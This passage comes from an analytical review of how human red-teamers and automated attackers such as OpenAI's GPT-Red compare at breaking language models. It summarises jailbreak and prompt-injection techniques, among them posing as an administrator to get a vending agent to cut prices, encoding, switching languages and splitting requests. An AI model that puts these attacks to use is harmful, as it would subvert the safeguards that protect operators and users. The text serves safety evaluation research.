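This is the best evidence so far that an automated attacker can discover a new type of readable attack. It is weaker evidence that people could not have found it themselves. People who had been attacking these models for years had apparently not used it widely, but anyone who has seen a model's reasoning could write an imitation of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that other researchers found the same attack at about the same time.

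#### The vending machine

OpenAI also set GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red tried to make Vendy do three things: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent.

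GPT-Red achieved all three goals. For the price cut, it added false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The test shows that its attacks can work both in a benchmark and on a real product. But no people attempted the same goals, so the test doesn't show that GPT-Red was better or faster than a person. Posing as an administrator is also one of the first things an experienced red-teamer would try.

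#### What still needed people

In these tests, OpenAI's researchers still had to choose the targets, the goals and usually the exact place where GPT-Red could insert its text. Microsoft's red-teamers had no such guidance when they used one prompt injection to learn the names of a product's internal functions and another to misuse those functions.

OpenAI says its result does not mean that GPT-Red is generally better than people, since people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red has not found. The company plans to continue human red-teaming, but its announcement does not list any attacks that people found and GPT-Red missed. Such a list would be more useful than the success rates for deciding which work to leave to people.

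OpenAI tested whether training against GPT-Red also protects a model against human attacks. When it replayed the human attacks from the arena on GPT-5.6, none worked. This is encouraging, but the attacks were months old, and the attackers had no chance to adapt them to the new model. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had resisted fixed sets of attacks, which shows that such tests can be misleading.

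### One result under several measures

People seem to have outperformed automated attackers in the 2025 study and done worse than them in the 2026 study, but the two studies measured different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the scoring is equally accurate for both.

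One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for GCG. The new method sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while GCG had only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The new method could therefore have scored higher even if each of its attempts was less likely to succeed than GCG's.

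On the 29 shared scenarios in the study by Nasr and colleagues, how people compare with the program depends heavily on the measure used. The study did not report hours or the total number of human queries, so the last three rows of the table assume that 300 people each made 50 attempts at a scenario, at three minutes per attempt, and that the program used all 800 of its queries, one after another, at a minute each.

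| Measure | People | Search | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per group: scenarios that anyone broke | 100% | 69% | People |
| Per person: the best participant | 75% | 69% | People, narrowly |
| Per person: the other two who tried all 29 | below 69% | 69% | Search |
| Per query: total for one scenario | 15,000 | 800 | Search |
| Per hour on the clock, if all work at once | 2.5 hours | 13 hours | People |
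| Per hour of human work | 750 hours | Set-up and checking only | Search |

The group result is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether a model can be broken at all, because a real product will face many attackers. The individual results are more useful for deciding whether to hire a single expert or run a program. The last row matters most for the claim that manual red-teaming takes too much expert time. On that measure, the search would still win easily if people needed only a tenth of the assumed hours.

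Even the query count can favour either side, depending on whose queries are included. Nasr and colleagues describe people as more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the automated search could use up to 800. The figure of 50 excludes queries by everyone else who attacked the same scenario.

In the contest's challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of human submissions succeeded, compared with almost 44% in the challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same defence. The group result still counts both challenges as complete successes because people broke both.

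If OpenAI's 13% is the average success rate of human attacks, it is in line with the 2025 contest, where most success rates per submission were below 15% when the target had no defence. The group as a whole could still have succeeded in a much larger share of scenarios. If each attack had an independent 13% chance of working, 20 attacks on a scenario would have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. Successes cluster in the easier scenarios, so the group's share would be lower than 94%, but it could still be far above 13%.

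The apparent reversal therefore has two causes. First, Nasr and colleagues measured people by the best result from a large group, while OpenAI apparently used an average. Second, the automated attacker improved. The 2025 search used a general-purpose model that was not trained to attack other models, whereas GPT-Red had practised against many models with an enormous computing budget. GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 on the hardest data-leak scenarios shows that this training helped. It is still unclear whether GPT-Red would beat a large group of people. Finding out would require comparing its 84% with the share of scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1.

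Scoring errors can distort such comparisons too. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that a judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the measured rate will on average be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems against which half of all attacks succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time for each system. For the first, it recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and miscounts 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%.

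A comparison can be misleading even when one judge scores both people and programs. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o often marked replies to automated attacks as harmful when the replies were incomplete or unrelated to the request. They had people check every reply it marked as harmful. Without this check, the automated attacks would have looked more successful than they were.

### Whether people will lose ground as models improve

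A comparison made today may not hold for later models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, predict that people will become less effective as the models they attack become more capable. They base this on more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model.

The researchers removed the attacking models' safety training so that the models would not refuse to help. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers, including TAP, to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests. An attacker succeeded on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

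More capable attackers broke more requests, and more capable targets were usually harder to break. Success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve. They convert each score *s* to log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which spreads out scores close to 100%, and define the capability gap *d* as the attacker's converted score minus the target's. The predicted share *R* of requests broken is then given by

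log(*R*/(1 − *R*)) = 1.73 × *d* − 0.79

To apply this to people, they assume a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.80, *d* is 0.79 and the formula predicts the person will break the target on 64% of the requests. The prediction falls to 31% for a target with the same score as the person, 11% for one that scores 0.95 and 2% for one that scores 0.98.

No people took part in the study. The forecast assumes that a person attacks as well as a language model with the same test score, but skill at attacking also depends on practice. Li and colleagues' red-teamers learned how each defence tended to respond and used that knowledge on later requests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their automated methods do not learn across requests. They also list several strategies people discovered that do not arise naturally in automated attacks, such as putting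 a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

GPT-Red is a further reason to doubt that a test score can serve as a measure of attacking skill. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI included ordinary training tasks to preserve its general abilities. Yet it became a much better attacker than GPT-5.5 on difficult targets. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not account for this kind of specialised training. If practice can make one model a better attacker than another with similar general abilities, it can presumably also create such a difference between a person and a model.

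Safety training also affects the result. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, so Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the general trend. A developer can therefore make human attackers less effective without making a model more capable, and a capable model with weak safeguards may still be easy to break.

The forecast's general direction is plausible. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak in the later of two models than in the earlier one, but they did find one. The forecast is about what an attacker can achieve in a session of 25 attempts. If a person had an 11% chance of jailbreaking the model on a given request in each session, and the sessions were independent, 20 sessions would raise the chance to 90%. The true figure could be lower, because some requests may fail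 on every attempt. Still, even if short sessions succeeded far less often, a patient expert might be able to break the model.

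## Experiments in getting more from expert time

Good tools might let an expert find faults faster, and clear instructions might direct testers to attacks they would otherwise miss. Since 2022, several teams have tried both. Others have had people choose what to attack while programs write the prompts.

### A rewriting tool for attackers

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to continue stories without introducing injuries. One model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier scored how likely that sentence was to introduce an injury. The system discarded sentences with high scores. Paid contractors attacked the system by writing passages that introduced an injury but still got a low score.

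Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. When they clicked on a word, it listed possible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. The tool gave the contractors some of the white-box information that GCG uses, and the contractors made sure that the passage still made sense and contained an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on the attacks and measured how long it took contractors to find new ones.

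| Classifier | Minutes per successful attack without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 | 13 |
| After training on attacks | 44 | 26 |

The tool reduced the time contractors took to break the classifier by 35% before the training and by 41% after it. But contractors with the tool still took longer to break the trained classifier than contractors without it had taken to break the original.

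Attacks that beat the trained classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Most of the remaining faults had therefore been there from the start, and the contractors had found other faults first. On ordinary stories, each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, which is too few to show whether the training had any effect.

Most of the contractors' later attacks were mild. In one of the worst that a researcher found in a small sample, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. But a researcher using the same tool for about an hour found a passage in which a man's heart explodes, killing him instantly. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers' different search strategies. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for a low score and a clear injury but did not reward severity. The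 measured increase in speed therefore applies mostly to finding borderline failures.

The researchers also had GPT-3 rewrite the contractors' handwritten attacks with new names and details, and kept the versions that the classifier accepted as safe. This added 12,514 passages to the training data, but people judged only 21% of them to be injurious, compared with 46% of the 1,492 handwritten ones. The rewriting added about 2,600 injurious examples to the roughly 700 handwritten ones, but people had to read all 12,514 passages to find them.

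### Instructions made of several parts

A cheaper way to change what testers find is to change what they are told to look for. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had a program write a new instruction for every conversation. It combined up to five parts:

- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how aggressive the tester should be
- what the tester should pretend to want, such as information or entertainment
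- a topic, which the tester could choose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group of people to target

In all, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. To measure coverage, the researchers compared a sample of these with Anthropic's 2022 conversations and with conversations from a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. A program sorted them all into 20 clusters of similar conversations, and reviewers labeled each cluster.

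The largest clusters in STAR were gender bias, racism and medical topics, as the organisers had intended. The other two exercises had more open instructions, and their testers concentrated on topics such as malicious requests and private data. STAR's more specific instructions gave the organisers more control over which topics testers covered, but the data do not show that testers covered more topics overall. The three largest clusters contained 56% of the conversations in STAR, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON.

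That control did make one fault easier to find. The instructions spread attacks fairly evenly over combinations of race and gender, so the researchers could compare them. Neither race nor gender made a significant difference by itself, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers who chose their own targets might not have collected enough conversations about each group to show this.

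Weidinger and colleagues say that the detailed instructions did not raise costs. This is plausible because a program wrote them, but no control group attacked the same model with open instructions. The red-teamers spent 1,614 hours on the conversations, or about 12 minutes each, and the people who judged the results spent another 1,622 hours. Better instructions for attackers therefore affect only about half of the hours. Testers can keep only so many requirements in mind, and strict instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge.

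In more recent simulations, Feffer and colleagues (2026) found that changing the risk named in an instruction affected the results about as much as changing the target model. Rewriting an instruction costs almost nothing, so an organiser with disappointing results should probably try that before paying for more expert time. But the attackers in this study were language models, and people may follow instructions less closely.

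### People choose the goals and programs write the attacks

An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, as Perez and colleagues' question writer did with the word "invisible". *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to prevent this by separating the choice of goals from the search for attacks.

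The goals can come from earlier manual red-teaming. OpenAI took several thousand harmful requests that red-teamers had written for Anthropic and had a language model turn each one into a goal and a test for whether a reply achieved it. The original requests almost never worked on the target, GPT-4 Turbo, but they covered many kinds of harm. If no such collection exists, a person can write a few examples and have a model produce hundreds more.

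A second model then learns to write attacks for these goals. It makes several attempts in a row, and its reward for each is a product:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applies only to the first attempt and the difference score only to later ones. Multiplying the scores keeps the attacker from neglecting any of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for difference gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36, so the attacker does better by trying something new.

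One version of the difference score compares only the style of attacks, not their subject. In the bookshop example, asking for a study guide to one novel and then to another would count as the same attack.

The table shows the results for harmful requests. The second column gives the share of attempts that produced any reply OpenAI's moderation program classified as harmful, and the last column gives the share that achieved the particular goal. A higher style diversity score means more varied styles.

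| Attacker | Any harmful reply | Style diversity | Particular goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.67 | – |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 96% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.21 | 1% |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.31 | 15% |
| Separate goals, rewarded for difference | 86% | 0.38 | 3% |
| Separate goals, rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.48 | 3% |

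Separating the goals made the attacks much more varied but somewhat less successful. However, the attackers mostly ignored the goals and wrote whatever would trigger the moderation program. A team would therefore have learned little from the 79% success rate about whether GPT-4 Turbo would explain a particular crime.

The method's attacks matched their goals more closely in prompt injection, where achieving the particular goal was the only measure of success. The untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts and the trained versions in 32% to 42%. The goals were mostly harmless, such as making the model include a certain phrase in its reply.

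Results also varied a lot between training runs. Beutel and colleagues write that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher diversity score. They do not report how much expert time the method saves.

#### Steering by a list of techniques

People can also supply the tactics for an automated attacker. *AutoPI* (2026) steers its attacker through PIAtlas, the list of 34 prompt injection techniques that Damianakis and Psounis published. In tests on one open model, the attacker succeeded with 31 of them. The best of three rival programs succeeded with 22, and all three together with 28. Six techniques, including encoding, switching languages and fiction, worked only for AutoPI, and three others worked only for its rivals.

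This is a measured gain in coverage by type of attack, though an attacker that succeeds more often also has more chances to add a technique to its count. On the tests that all the programs shared, AutoPI succeeded less often when it aimed for coverage (74%) than when it aimed for success (87%). The list also limits what can count as coverage, as AutoRedClaw's grid does.

#### Personas

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites attack prompts from the point of view of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. In automated tests, the program had a higher share of successful attacks than an earlier program, and its prompts were no less varied. The size of the gain depended on the persona.

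The researchers then let 11 people who work in industry write their own personas and edit the results. Participants reported that the program's suggestions led them to ideas they would not have had alone, even when they did not use them as written. If so, such tools can improve coverage as well as save time. But the evidence comes from a few people's impressions, and red-teamers in earlier interviews wanted automated help but did not rely on the tools they had. People also held back more when they wrote a persona in the first person, so a tool's design can affect which attacks they try.

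### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The largest measured benefit of expert judgement comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500, including blocks that usually work and leaving out those that usually don't.

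The researchers tried every combination on four leading models, using requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests in each area and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

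| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's jailbreaks add to those from the random combinations because they come from a separate set. The expert's set was half as large as the random one, so comparing raw counts understates the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 26. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several areas of harm, although the expert had not adapted them to any particular model.

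This is strong evidence that a little expertise can make an automated search much more productive, though it comes from a single red-teamer. Timm and colleagues do not report how long the selection took. If each combination took five minutes, the selection would have taken about 42 hours. If the red-teamer's time cost $100 an hour, that comes to $4,200, or about $11 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

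#### What the prices include

The prices of $58 and $278 cover only the fees for sending prompts to the models, not the work of building the toolkit, collecting the techniques and writing the requests. Timm and colleagues say the figures are for an attacker who already has their tools. An hour of a skilled tester's time at $100 would cost more than the average search on Grok 4.5.

The estimated price of a jailbreak also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5, while an alternative calculation in the full report gives $206. The alternative assumes an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, confirms that a promising one is reliable, and gets less credit for near-duplicates. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

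The $14,000 is a lower limit based on the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that an attacker who picks at random would have to test at least about 330 combinations on average. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who search differently. The researchers left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies, including GCG, because these cost too much to run on this scale. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

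#### Whether the expert found new weaknesses

The expert found many more jailbreaks but apparently no new kinds of weakness. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations and the expert's combinations did best in nearly the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

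The design made this result likely because the expert had to use the same 67 blocks as the program and spread the combinations evenly over 23 basic strategies. Someone free to invent a technique might have found a different weakness. FAR.AI reported in its announcement that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, which is unsurprising given these restrictions.

#### Errors in the grading

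Language models graded the replies. When FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore have had a measured success rate of about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so a perfect jailbreak would have scored about 67% on average and usually failed the test.

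This may be one reason why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same graders confirmed ten on the older Grok 4.3. The graders probably recognise complete answers more often than partial ones. The errors probably don't explain the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since the hand check included 200 replies from the same two companies' earlier models and found no successful attacks among them.

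### What is left for people to do

Tools have made attacks faster to write, but people still do much of the judging. Someone first has to decide what counts as harm. OpenAI says that after a campaign, a developer must work out whether each example breaks an existing policy or shows that a new one is needed. The developer is still responsible for choosing the rule, which a program can then apply thousands of times.

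Even with a written rule, STAR's judges disagreed about whether a story that contains stereotypes promotes them, and whether a chatbot is at fault when a user tricks it. When two judges were far apart, a third read their reasons and gave another opinion. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate speech conversations, compared with 41% for other judges, but red-teamers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful at attacking. An organiser with few testers from a particular group should therefore probably prioritise having them judge over having them attack.

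Redwood's researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to train a language model to attack their classifier. They had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury, so they rewarded the attacker when two classifiers disagreed. It often found harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and its attacks became repetitive. The researchers gave up on the idea. Automated attackers have improved greatly since then, as GPT-Red shows, but OpenAI trained it on goals whose success a program could check.

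Specialist answers are even harder to judge. FAR.AI paid outside experts to review 180 of its 360 requests, with two experts for each. The experts sometimes disagreed on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with legitimate work. Nobody checked whether the models' answers were correct. The red-teamers who labelled the answers were not experts in these subjects and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. The leaderboard therefore measures whether safeguards fail, but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

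An expert's time may be best spent on such questions and on subjects that have no collection of attacks yet. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed called this lack of existing attacks a cold start, in which experts from each field have to supply the first examples and principles before anyone can train an automated tool.

Noticing a kind of failure that nobody has specified is the hardest task to hand over. STAR's comparison covered the three red-teaming exercises and about 3,200 conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 44% of the flagged conversations fell into two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. These clusters made up less than 2% of the conversations in each red-teaming exercise. Many of the flagged replies may have been merely unhelpful, and STAR's testers could not upload images. Still,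 neither open nor detailed instructions led testers to the problems that users reported most often, and a program with the same goals would probably have missed them too.
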